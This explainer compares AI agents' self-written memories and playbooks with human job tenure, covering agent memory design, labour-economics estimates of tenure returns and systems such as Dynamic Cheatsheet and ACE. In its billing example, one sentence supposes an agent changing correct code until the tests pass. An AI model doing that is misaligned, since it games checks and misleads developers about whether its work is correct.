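# AI agents' self-written memories and playbooks as a substitute for job tenure

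## What are agent memories and playbooks, and why compare them with tenure?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step until the task is finished. Agent memory is what the agent carries over from one session to the next. In most products it is ordinary text. The agent or a person writes down something worth keeping, a program saves it, and the agent starts a later session with that text in view. A playbook is a collection of these texts, made up of short lessons and procedures for one kind of work. Because the collection grows as the agent works, people who build agents compare it with the know-how an employee gains over months in a job.

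### Why an agent starts each run as a newcomer

An agent runs on a base model, a trained model that consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they do not change afterward, however many tasks the agent completes. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened and its own earlier steps. Software called the harness runs the tools, loads text into the window and saves files. A run, or session, is one stretch of work that begins with an empty window. When the run ends, the window empties again, and the next run gets back only what the harness saved and reloads. Engineers call a system that keeps nothing from run to run stateless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what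 came before."

A formula in Luo, Tian and colleagues' *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, shows where learning can enter. They write the agent's action at step *t* as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, $\mathcal{I}$ for the standing instructions and $o_t$ for what the agent has just observed. $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory store, the files or database outside the model, and $m_t$ is the part of the store that the harness fetches for this step. If the instructions stay the same, $\mathcal{M}$ is the only term on the right-hand side that earlier runs can have improved. A lesson in the store helps the agent only if the harness retrieves it into the context window.

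Engineers don't keep everything in the context window because models recall its contents less accurately as it fills, an effect called context rot, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. This happens partly because models relate every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other one, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairs. The engineer Addy Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, treats the finite window and the missing state between sessions as separate obstacles. A window ten times as large would let a single run go on for longer, but something would still have to put Monday's material into Tuesday's window.

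Agents adapt within a run because a correction made early in a session stays in the context window and shapes what the model does later. When a long run nearly fills the window, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary in a fresh window. Anthropic researchers define agent memory in *The components of agent memory* (2026), which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarised in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026). According to that summary, agent memory is knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps across sessions, which excludes changes to the weights, learning inside one conversation, and compaction.

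### A billing bug on Monday

Suppose a small software company uses an agent on its billing system. On Monday a developer asks it to fix a bug that charges customers twice when they switch plans mid-month. The agent finds the faulty function, corrects it and runs the tests. Eleven of them fail. It suspects its own change and rewrites the function twice, with no effect, before it notices that every failure involves a customer record left in the test database by an earlier test run. The agent runs the reset script, the tests pass, and it submits the fix, having spent half its time on the database problem.

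The corrected function stays in the company's code, but the agent's findings about the database were only in its context window and disappear when the run ends.

On Tuesday a second ticket arrives, about the tax on refunds. The same base model opens the same code with the same skills it had on Monday morning. If Monday's run saved nothing, the tests fail again and the agent again looks for the fault in its own work. This time it might break correct code by changing it until the tests pass against the leftover rows. If Monday's run saved a note like "Reset the test database before running the billing tests", and the harness loads it, the agent runs the reset script before starting on the refunds. A human developer who had lost half of Monday to that database would remember to reset it without a note.

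When the agent writes the line on Monday, it doesn't know that Tuesday's ticket will touch the billing tests, so it has to guess whether the line will be useful. Anthropic's researchers describe the central difficulty of agent memory as deciding what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. The line is also only advice. If the agent had instead changed the test command to always reset the database, no later run or human colleague would need to know about the problem. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly recommends that users have the harness automatically run any action that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit, because Claude reads its notes as context and may not follow them.

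### Transcript, note, lesson and playbook

Writers on the subject use "memory" loosely for several kinds of record. They differ in length and in purpose.

| Record | What it holds | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Everything the agent read, wrote and did in one run, in order | The ticket, the code, eleven failures, two useless rewrites, the reset |
| Note of facts | Something true of the workplace, without advice | "All billing tests share one database, and test runs leave rows in it." |
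| Lesson | A short statement, written after a task, meant to guide later tasks | "Reset the test database before running the billing tests." |
| Playbook | A collection of lessons and procedures that later runs read | A page on billing work: how to reset and test, which plan types to check, who approves changes to invoices |

A transcript is the most complete of these records but the least convenient to reuse, since a few long ones would fill the context window. In practice, transcripts serve as raw material. Claude Code deletes old ones after a set period but keeps the memory files. Anthropic also sells "dreaming", an offline review that checks and reorganises stored notes between runs. Anthropic tells developers that a dream takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a separate new store.

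The same file often contains both facts and lessons, which go out of date at different rates. In Anthropic's test of Claude on the video game *Pokémon*, the agent kept a running tally of how many levels one of its creatures had gained in training and also recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. The tally was out of date within minutes, but the record of attacks could help in any later battle.

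Luo and colleagues separate lessons from playbooks by the number of runs behind them. "Storage" keeps the whole transcript of each run. "Reflection" produces a critique or correction from a single transcript. "Experience" extracts general rules from a batch of similar transcripts, and the rules must be far shorter than the combined transcripts. Monday's line about the database is a reflection because it rests on one run, and perhaps the database was dirty only because somebody had interrupted a test that morning. The rule would be better supported if the same failure had turned up in ten runs. Real playbooks mix reflections with rules drawn from many runs, and an agent on a later run usually cannot tell from a line's wording how much evidence supports it.

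### Notes by people and notes by the agent

Claude Code loads two sets of text at the start of every session. People write the first, in files named CLAUDE.md, which contain build commands, coding conventions and rules that always apply. Claude writes the second, called auto memory, and decides what a future conversation might need. It saves four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find information outside the project.

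Anthropic's advice on when a person should add to CLAUDE.md resembles advice on training a new colleague. Anthropic suggests adding an entry when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, when a user types a correction that they also typed last session, or when "a new teammate would need the same context to be productive". In the billing example, a developer who watched Monday's run could have written the line about the database, and the agent would have read it the same way on Tuesday.

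In practice, people and agents can both contribute to the same file. A user can tell Claude to remember that the API tests need a local copy of the Redis database, and Claude will save that information in auto memory. A command in Claude Code also has the model inspect the code and draft a CLAUDE.md, which people then refine.

It still matters whether a person or an agent drew the conclusion behind a note. A developer who writes "reset the database first" has usually seen the problem and can answer questions about it next month, whereas an agent that writes the same words has inferred them from one run that has since ended. Claude saves its auto memory without waiting for anyone to check it, though users can open, correct and delete these plain-text notes. The comparison with tenure mainly concerns such self-written notes, because when people write every instruction, they do the learning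 and the agent only reads the result.

### The comparison with tenure

Tenure is the time a worker has spent with one employer. If stored lessons work like tenure, an agent with a year of notes should do the work better than the same agent on its first day, much as an employee with a year on the job usually does better than an equally able new hire.

The comparison comes partly from the makers of the models. Anthropic's guide to writing instructions, *Prompting best practices*, compares Claude to "a brilliant but new employee" who does not yet know how the reader's organisation does things. Osmani quotes another Anthropic post, which describes a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. This image fits the gap between an agent's runs. Unlike a human newcomer, an agent without a memory store still starts with no knowledge of its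 earlier work on its two-hundredth day.

The comparison between agent memory and job tenure works best when it leaves out general ability. An experienced accountant who changes firms brings her knowledge of accounting but leaves behind her knowledge of the old firm's clients, software and managers. An agent gets the first kind of knowledge from its base model and has to get the second from its memory store. A fair test therefore keeps the model the same and varies only the store. Researchers can give an agent a series of related tasks with its memory kept, give the same agent the same series with its memory wiped between tasks, and subtract the second score from the first. This difference, the memory gain, is narrower than the general improvement of AI systems, most of which comes from new models and would also benefit an agent that keeps no notes.

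### The argument that models do not learn on the job

The best-known statement of the case against is a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast. He argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models do not improve with practice as people do. Many people instead blamed cautious management.

He argues that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. A language model may start out better than the average person at a given task, he writes, but its user is stuck with the abilities it has out of the box. Changing the instructions helps a little, but the model improves far less than a human employee would. His evidence came from his own business, where he estimated he had spent over a hundred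 hours building small tools to clean up interview transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then became good after he rewrote some of them and told it what was wrong. The model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

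He argued that written notes, the natural remedy, would fail for much of this work. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by correspondence. A student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the instructions. No student ever learns to play this way, however good the instructions become, because playing takes practice, listening and adjustment by the same person. He expected summaries of experience to be "brittle" outside software engineering, where much of the work is already text. Even in software engineering, he had seen Claude Code sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken real effort, because the summary made during compaction had left out the reason for it.

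He also considered training the model further on the job's own tasks. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to how well its attempts turn out, can improve a model at a task that someone has set up for training. His human editors didn't need anyone to set up a training task for each part of their work. They learned by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

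Dwarkesh therefore thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had argued on the podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Dwarkesh answered that models might well do many of the subtasks, but could not work as employees while they were unable to build up context. He still expected the value of AI to jump sharply once models could learn on the job, partly because many copies could pool what each had learned, and he gave even odds that this would happen by 2032. His test is the most demanding form of the comparison with tenure. Six months after he hires an AI video editor, it should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as deeply as a human editor would.

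The essay is modest evidence, since it reports one user's experience with the models of mid-2025 and describes no trial in which an agent kept its own lessons from session to session. The saxophone example also favours his side, because playing one is a bodily skill and few office jobs are. His case against written notes depends on how much of a job a person can put into sentences. The billing lesson can be stated fully in one sentence, but a good editor's knowledge of which thirty seconds of an interview people will want to watch may not be expressible in any number of them. Most jobs involve some knowledge of each kind.

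## What does a worker gain from years in the same job?

Dwarkesh's test for an AI video editor assumes that six months in a job make a human editor much better at it. After decades of research, labour economists still disagree about how much a worker gains by staying with one employer. *Returns to Tenure* (Theodoropoulos and Singleton, 2026) compares forty-seven studies from thirteen countries. It reports that estimates of the pay gain from up to ten years with one employer usually range from close to zero to nearly 30 percent, though a few in its table are higher.

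Economists can't erase what a worker has learned on the job and test her again, as researchers can by wiping an AI agent's memory store, so they rely on records of people who stayed and people who left. Most study pay, because surveys and payrolls record it for everyone, whereas few employers keep usable records of what each person produces.

### The wage equation

Most of the literature starts from one equation. Robert Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, the working paper behind a much-cited article of 1991, writes it as

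$$y_{ijt} = \beta_1 X_{ijt} + \beta_2 T_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ijt} = \phi_{ijt} + \mu_i + \nu_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the logarithm of the hourly wage of person *i* in job *j* in year *t*, $X$ is the person's total years of work, and $T$ is their years with the current employer. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the return to tenure, meaning the extra pay from one more year with this employer beyond what a year of work anywhere would add. Surveys do not record the remaining terms, which are the person's ability ($\mu_i$), match quality, or how well the person suits the job ($\phi_{ijt}$), and general shocks and errors in the data ($\nu_{ijt}$).

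A plain regression of pay on experience and tenure goes wrong if tenure is related to ability or match quality. Suppose a firm hires ten clerks every year. Five suit the work and earn £20 an hour, five do not and earn £16, and nobody ever gets a raise. Within five years the unsuited clerks have all left. New hires now average £18 and the five-year veterans £20, so five years of tenure seem to raise pay by 11 percent, although no clerk's pay has risen. Topel expresses the error by supposing that match quality varies with the other two variables:

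$$\phi_{ijt} = b_1 X_{ijt} + b_2 T_{ijt} + u_{ijt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E(\hat\beta_2) = \beta_2 + b_2$$

In the clerks' case, $\beta_2$ is zero and the whole 11 percent is $b_2$. Ability can cause the same problem, because more able people may both earn more and change jobs less often.

Topel doubts that the bias must run in this direction. The five leavers in the example drop out of sight, but in a national survey they reappear as new hires elsewhere, usually in better-paid jobs. Suppose tenure has no effect on pay and people accept any offer that beats their current wage. A worker's wage is then the best offer she has had so far. That offer tends to be better the more offers she has received, and their number grows with experience. Her tenure measures only how long ago the best one came, so it has no link with match quality once experience is held fixed. If tenure does raise pay, an outside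 offer must also make up for what she would lose by leaving, so people move only for unusually good matches. New hires then look better than they otherwise would, and the regression understates the return to tenure. On this view, theory leaves the sign of $b_2$ open. Most studies that adjust for match quality have nevertheless found a smaller return than the plain regression gives.

Following one person through one job removes the effects of ability and match quality, as long as both stay constant. But each year in a job adds a year of both experience and tenure, so a worker's raises show only the sum $\beta_1 + \beta_2$. To separate the two terms, economists need data on people who change jobs, and people do not change jobs at random. The dispute over tenure is largely about how to make this separation.

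### Seven percent, eleven percent or twenty-eight

Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko (1987) studied white American men in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same households since 1968. They used an instrumental variable, a stand-in for tenure that moves with it but has no connection with the unseen quality of the worker or the match. For each year of a job they took tenure minus its average over the years in which the survey observed that job:

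$$\tilde T_{ijt} = T_{ijt} - \bar T_{ij}$$

If the survey covers a job in its second, third and fourth years, the instrument takes the values −1, 0 and 1. These values are the same for a good job and a bad one, so the instrument is unrelated to anything that stays fixed throughout a job. In Theodoropoulos and Singleton's table, the plain regression gave a 30 percent return to ten years of tenure, and using the instrument cut it to 2.7 percent. Altonji and Shakotko preferred 6.6 percent, which allows for more experienced people having had longer to find a good match. Katharine Abraham and Henry Farber reached a similar conclusion in the same year by adding the eventual length of each job to the regression as a sign of its quality. The return for non-union blue-collar workers dropped from 1.42 to 0.24 percent a year.

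Topel used the same survey and found a return to tenure four times as large. He first measured how fast pay grew among men who stayed in a job. For a man just entering the labour force, it grew by 0.126 log points a year, which combines the returns to experience and tenure. (A log point is a difference of one in the logarithm of the wage, so 0.10 log points is a rise of about 10.5 percent.) He then compared the starting pay of men who had begun their jobs at different stages of their careers. Since everyone begins a job with zero tenure, differences in starting pay should reflect experience, which came out at 0.071 a year. Subtracting this from 0.126 leaves about 0.055 for the first year of tenure. The gains shrink as the years pass, and ten years of tenure add up to 0.246 log points, or 28 percent. The plain regression gave 0.300 log points for the same ten years.

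"Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages" (Topel, 1991) estimates that ten years in the same job raise a man's wage by 28 percent, and Topel called this a lower bound. He estimated the return to earlier work experience at 0.071 log points a year by comparing men who started jobs with different amounts of experience. A man who starts a job after fifteen years of work has had more chances to find a good match than one who starts after two, so part of the 0.071 comes from better matches. Overestimating the return to experience underestimates the return to tenure, because the two must add up to the yearly wage growth measured within jobs.

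To explain the gap with the 1987 result, Topel repeated the earlier procedure and changed one thing at a time. With the survey's raw tenure records, the return to twenty years of tenure was 0.052 log points. In 36 percent of cases, a man's reported tenure rose by less than a year from one year to the next, though he had stayed in the job. Correcting the records raised the return to 0.161. Using experience at the start of the job instead of current experience raised it to 0.252. Dropping a time trend, which Altonji and Shakotko had included to allow for general wage growth, raised it to 0.316, close to the 0.338 from Topel's own method.

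The time trend is the most debatable of these changes. Pay in the household survey grew about 7 percent faster during the 1970s than pay in the Current Population Survey, a larger American survey that draws fresh samples. Topel thought that men in the household survey had found better matches over time, so he adjusted pay by an index from the larger survey. If the faster growth had another cause, his index leaves that growth in the data, and his method counts it as a return to tenure.

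In *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, Altonji and Williams (2005) re-estimated the return using data similar to those in both earlier studies. They estimated that ten years of tenure raises wages by 0.11 log points, which is above the 1987 estimate of 0.066 and far below Topel's. They attribute his larger estimate to the adjustment for general wage growth, differences between the two estimators, and a mismatch between the years in which wages and tenure were measured. Topel's wages were average hourly earnings over a calendar year, reported in interviews the following year. A new hire's recorded wage could therefore include pay from the previous job, so Altonji and Williams also examined observations that might span two jobs. They suspect that even 0.11 is too high because of the wage measure that all the studies share.

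| Work | How it separates tenure from the rest | Pay gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Altonji and Shakotko, plain regression | It does not | 30% |
| Altonji and Shakotko, preferred estimate | Tenure relative to its average in the same job | 6.6% |
| Topel | Raises within jobs, minus the effect of experience on starting pay | 28% |
| Altonji and Williams | Both methods, with wages, dates and trends re-examined | About 11% |

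Later work has not settled the disagreement. In *Interfirm Mobility, Wages and the Returns to Seniority and Experience* (2009), Buchinsky, Fougère and colleagues jointly estimated whether a person works, whether he changes employer and what he earns. They found higher returns to seniority than Topel did for high-school dropouts, high-school graduates and college graduates. When they applied the earlier methods to their own sample, they reproduced both earlier results, so a difference in samples is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

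Theodoropoulos and Singleton ran a similar check by applying two methods to the same workers and wages in British payroll data from 2005 to 2020, with 154,199 worker–firm pairings. The Altonji–Shakotko method gave a wage gain from tenure that peaked at 0.065 log points (about 6.7 percent) after ten years. The other method, which allows a separate pay level for every pairing and then separates the effects of experience and tenure as Topel did, gave a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero for nearly twenty years.

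A different problem pushes estimates of the return to tenure down. In good years, firms often raise pay and hire at the same time, so high pay coincides with low average tenure. When Snell and colleagues (2018), cited in the review, accounted for each firm's good and bad years in German and Portuguese data, the estimated return rose by 20 to 40 percent. The estimated pay gain from ten years of tenure was then about 12 percent in large German firms and 9 percent in Portuguese ones.

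Altonji and Williams's estimate that ten years with an employer raise pay by about a tenth is the most useful figure for American men of that period, because they examined the choices made by both sides of the debate. The British result, however, shows how easily that effect can disappear. Most of the 30 percent pay gap between a ten-year veteran and a newcomer probably comes from something other than time with that employer.

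### Employer, industry or occupation

An accountant who moves from one hospital to another can still use her accounting skills and her knowledge of how hospitals bill. Her years at the first hospital taught her about an employer, an industry and an occupation at once, and a count of those years cannot separate the three. In an early attempt to divide wage growth by source, *Labor Mobility and Wages* (Mincer and Jovanovic, 1979) estimated that roughly half of lifetime wage growth comes from general experience, a quarter from experience with particular firms and a quarter from moving between firms.

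Derek Neal (1995) studied workers who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own, comparing those who found new work in the same industry with those who had to switch industries. Both groups lost anything that was useful only at the old firm. But those who stayed in their industry kept a large part of the pay that had gone with their old tenure, while those who switched lost much more. Much of what looked like knowledge of one firm therefore seems to have been knowledge of an industry. Theodoropoulos and Singleton suggest that some people also suit an industry better than others do, so moving within it preserves a good match as well as a skill.

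Parent's *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* makes the same point using the survey that Topel used. Once the wage equation includes total experience in the industry, the return to seniority with the employer almost disappears, and in some occupations it turns negative.

Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) added occupational tenure to employer tenure, industry tenure and overall experience in one equation for white male household heads in the same American survey. Using detailed categories for occupation and industry, they estimated that eight years with an employer raised pay by 0.44 percent. On this estimate, an experienced electrician earns more because of his years as an electrician, and it hardly matters who employed him. Dobbie and colleagues (2014) similarly found that in Australia, time in the occupation accounts for most of the apparent return to time in the job.

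British data suggest that experience in an industry or occupation explains only part of the wage return to staying with one employer. In one specification, Zangelidis (2008) found a return of 6.4 percent to ten years with an employer, which fell to a little over 5 percent after he added industry and occupational experience. The estimate also depends on how finely researchers define occupations, because a coarse definition attributes more of the return to employer tenure.

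Studying workers whose firms closed separates the portable part more directly. Bingley and Westergaard-Nielsen (2003) studied Danish workers who found new work within a year after their private-sector employer shut down. They estimated how much pay rose with tenure at the old firm, first in the old job and then in the new one. If old tenure still raises pay in the new job, the worker has kept some of what it provided. The difference between the two estimates, which is the part lost in the closure, was about 0.2 percent per year of tenure in 1980 and 0.7 percent in 1998, out of a total of 2 to 3 percent. The sample excludes workers who took longer than a year to find a job, and they may have lost more.

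Topel tabulated 4,367 American men who had lost a job to a layoff or plant closing in the previous five years and had found another. The new job paid about 9 percent less per week than the old one for men who had held the old job for up to five years, 20 percent less after six to ten years, and 36 percent less after more than twenty. Topel's estimate of the return to fifteen years of tenure, 0.283 log points, almost equals the average loss of 0.282 among men with eleven to twenty years, which he takes as support for the estimate. He acknowledges that the losses could also arise if long jobs had paid well from the start, so the table cannot show whether the men lost a gain from tenure or a good match.

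### Pay is not output

All these estimates are of wages, which an employer can raise for reasons unrelated to what the worker can do. In Edward Lazear's account of deferred compensation (1981), a firm pays people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are older, so that they have something to lose by slacking. Pay then rises with tenure even if output stays flat. Collective agreements can have the same effect. Topel found similar returns to ten years of tenure in professional and service jobs, non-union manual jobs and union manual jobs, at 0.20 to 0.24 log points. But a union member who lost his job and had to take non-union work would lose nearly 40 percent, because he would give up both his seniority and the union's pay premium, which he received for holding the job rather than for his skill.

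Wage studies can also understate the knowledge that makes a long-serving employee hard to replace. If that knowledge is useful only to her present employer, no other firm will bid for it, and her employer need not pay her for it. Adda and Dustmann (2023) estimate a return to tenure close to zero in Germany, but warn that this does not show an absence of firm-specific skill, since weak competition for a worker can keep her wages below what she produces.

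Caplin and colleagues (2023) asked managers at Danish firms how productivity and pay change as employees gain tenure, and how far earlier relevant experience makes up for time in the firm. Managers reported that productivity grew faster than pay and that earlier experience only partly made up for tenure, to a degree that varied widely between jobs. Of these results, this is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to hire an outsider. But it rests on managers' judgement, and a manager who has watched someone for five years may remember the improvement as larger than it was.

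Gagliardi, Grinza and Rycx (2023) used Belgian data linking firms to their employees over several years to study tenure and output. They estimated production functions, which relate a firm's output to its capital and labour, and added the tenure of its workforce. Longer tenure was associated with higher productivity, though each further year added less. The effect was stronger in industrial and capital-intensive firms and where work was routine and less complex. Perhaps repetition in a fixed setting helps more with routine work, while complex work depends more on what a person knew before starting the job. The study measures each firm's workforce as a whole, so it cannot show which employees improved or what they learned.

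Several results suggest that the gains come early. Topel predicts that a man with ten years of work experience will get a 6.8 percent raise in his first year with an employer, but only 2.6 percent in his tenth. Using Norwegian administrative records, Ding (2022) finds that returns to tenure are concentrated in the first years of a job and that later pay growth comes mainly from general experience. If pay follows learning at all closely, employees may learn most of what they can from a particular workplace within a few years.

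Some of the learning comes from colleagues. Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2021) model teams in which people learn from coworkers who know more than they do and keep what they learned when they leave. In their model, tenure matters because it is time spent near good teachers. Hong and Lattanzio (2025) studied wages when coworkers joined or left a workplace and found that better colleagues raised a worker's later pay growth for several years, most of all for young and recently hired workers. Earlier studies had found smaller effects. Cornelissen, Dustmann and Schönberg (2017), for example, found only small average effects on current wages after accounting for differences among workers, firms and occupations.

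### The components of tenure

A developer with four years at the billing company from the earlier example differs from an equally able new hire in several ways, only some of which economists can measure.

- Knowledge of the place means the company's systems, customers, records and habits, such as the test database that needs resetting. Economists infer its value. What they measure is the pay that workers lose on leaving, which also contains seniority pay, union premiums and good matches. It is probably the part that written notes can carry most easily.
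- Practised skill is what the developer does faster and more accurately because she has done it many times. Its portable part is fairly well measured, through the pay that follows people within an industry or occupation. Whether the Belgian gains in routine work come from practice is an inference, since a firm's output does not show who learned what.
- Knowledge of people includes who understands the tax rules, who answers messages and who will object to a change. The value of this is inferred too. The studies of coworkers measure how much a person learns from able colleagues, which is a different benefit from knowing whom to ask.
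- Trust and authority let the developer change an invoice without asking first. The nearest measurement concerns seniority, in the sense of a worker's rank by length of service among colleagues. Buhai and colleagues (2014) added this rank to the wage equation, and with the Altonji–Shakotko method the Danish return to ten years of tenure fell from 5.3 to 3.3 percent and the Portuguese return from 13 to 12 percent. Pay that goes with rank may reflect trust or merely a pay scale, so the value of trust itself remains an inference.
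- Match quality is how well she suits this job. Economists measure it indirectly, through pay that stays high or low for as long as a person and a firm remain together. In the British data, allowing for it removed the return to tenure altogether. Topel and Ward (1992) attributed about a third of young American men's early wage growth to changing employers, and they read this growth as a gain in match quality. Unlike the other four, a good match can exist on the first day, and the years in the job may only show that it was there.

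## How does an agent write lessons and use them later?

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) names three steps that a lesson goes through between runs: grow, judge and serve. The model writes lessons from its own transcripts and then judges which ones help. The harness adds some of them to the model's prompt (the text it receives) on later tasks.

### The loop step by step

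Splitting the loop a little more finely shows what each step needs.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | The task, the standing instructions and any lessons from the store | A transcript and a result |
| Read the transcript | The transcript, with test results or the correct answer if anyone has them | A diagnosis of what worked, what failed and why |
| Write lessons | The diagnosis, and often the existing playbook | New lessons, each a sentence or a short procedure |
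| Keep some | The new lessons and the old store | An updated store, after the system merges duplicates and drops or rewrites entries |
| Serve some | The next task and the store | The lessons that the next run will have in its context window |

In most designs, the same base model does the first three steps under different instructions, and ordinary code can do much of the last two. The second step depends heavily on feedback. A crash or a failed test shows the model that something went wrong, but a bad meeting summary produces no such signal. Without feedback, the model has to judge its own work, and it can save a wrong judgement as a lesson.

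Pham and colleagues give a simple condition for a useful playbook. If $y(x,S)$ is the agent's score on task $x$ when the harness serves the set of lessons $S$, the value of that set is its average score over tasks:

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}[y(x,S)], \qquad \text{and the playbook helps only if } V(S) > V(\emptyset)$$

The empty set $\emptyset$ stands for an agent with no lessons. The difference between the two sides is the memory gain.

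### Reflections, code, insights and workflows

Early systems differed mainly in what they stored. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, the model wrote a short account of what had gone wrong after a failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. Voyager, an agent from the same year that plays *Minecraft*, saved programs that worked and could call them later from larger programs.

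ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues (2024), stored insights, general statements that the model drew from a set of training tasks and then scored by voting. Agent Workflow Memory, by Wang and colleagues (2025), stored workflows, the reusable sequences of steps in tasks that an agent had completed on websites. Simple workflows could become parts of more complex ones. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) cite relative improvements for Agent Workflow Memory of 24.6 percent on Mind2Web and 51.1 percent on WebArena, two tests of web browsing. A rise from 20 to 30 percent of tasks, for example, would be a relative improvement of 50 percent. They also point out that Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes, so an agent that repeatedly fails the same way learns nothing from those failures.

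### Dynamic Cheatsheet: rewriting the whole sheet

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model one sheet of notes that it rewrites after every question. Their basic version has two parts, a generator that answers and a curator that updates the sheet:

$$\tilde y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, $M_i$ is the sheet at that point and $\tilde y_i$ is the model's answer. The curator is the same model with different instructions. It reads the old sheet, the question and the answer, without being told whether the answer was right, and returns a complete new sheet. It looks for anything in the answer that could be reused on later questions, corrects or removes entries that have turned out wrong or inferior, and keeps the sheet short.

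A second version starts by finding the three past questions most similar to the new one. It gives the curator those questions and the model's old answers, and answers the new question only after the curator has updated the sheet. This version can retrieve an old case that was never added to the sheet, which helps when the questions cover many subjects.

The best-known result comes from the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7 right (23.3 percent) with a short prompt and 15 right (50.0 percent) with the sheet. But the version with the sheet also had longer instructions, which encouraged the model to plan its solution and write code. With those instructions and an empty sheet, the model got 11 right. The memory therefore added only four correct answers, which is a small difference on 30 questions.

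The gain was much larger on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10 percent of 100 puzzles with the short prompt, 19 percent with the longer instructions and an empty sheet, and 99 percent with the second version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. The curator put the program on the sheet, and the model reused it for nearly every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12 to 14 percent. The Game of 24 suits this design unusually well because one program solves all 100 puzzles.

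The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude's score rose from 59.6 to 68.7 percent with the second version, while GPT-4o's barely changed. On engineering questions, GPT-4o did worse with the basic version (44.0 percent) than with the short prompt (53.2 percent). Smaller models gained little. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to what those models stored, since a model that seldom finds a correct solution fills its sheet with partial and mistaken ones.

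### ACE: adding lessons one by one

A model that has to rewrite a long playbook after every task tends to shorten it, and can lose most of it in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system designed to avoid this by never asking the model to rewrite the playbook. ACE divides the work among three roles, all filled by the same model in the main tests.

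1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt.
2. The Reflector reads the transcript with whatever feedback exists, such as error messages, test results or a known correct solution. It writes down what went wrong, the root cause, what the agent should have done and the main insight to remember. It also marks the playbook entries involved as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The Curator compares the reflection with the current playbook and returns only the lessons that are missing from it.

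Ordinary code then inserts the new lessons into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often the Reflector has marked it helpful or harmful. To remove near-duplicates, the code compares the entries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It can do this after every addition or only when the playbook outgrows the context window.

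The instructions to the Reflector contain worked examples of the lessons ACE aims for. In one, an agent has to add up money that its user exchanged with roommates. It gets 79 when the correct total is 1,068. The error arises because the agent guesses who the roommates are by searching payment descriptions for words like "rent" instead of checking the user's phone contacts, which list relationships. The lesson for the playbook is to identify people through the phone's contacts and never through indirect clues. The same lesson would apply to a task about the user's colleagues or relatives.

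That example comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email, payments and music. Agents get one score for the share of individual tasks they complete and a stricter one for the share of scenarios in which they complete every variant of a task, usually three. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the base model, a plain agent averaged 42.4 percent across both scores on the normal and harder test sets. After ACE had built a playbook from training tasks, the average was 59.4 percent. The paper's headline gain of 10.6 percent is smaller because it is ACE's average lead over rival methods. Two of those rivals, Dynamic Cheatsheet and GEPA, which repeatedly proposes and tests new instructions, reached 51.9 and 46.4 percent. The prompts for ACE and the plain agent are nearly the same apart from the playbook, so other differences in the prompts probably explain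 little of the 17-point gain.

A variant of the test comes closer to learning on the job. The agent started with an empty playbook, took the test tasks one at a time, and added lessons after each. It averaged 56.1 percent, and starting with the playbook from the training tasks raised this to 59.5 percent. In both cases, the Reflector relied on what happened when the agent's code ran and did not see correct solutions.

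Zhang and colleagues also tested how much it matters to update the playbook in small pieces. On AppWorld's normal test set, the plain agent averaged 53.3 percent. ACE averaged 56.9 percent when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time and 70.3 percent when it only added lessons, so most of the gain came from adding lessons instead of rewriting the playbook.

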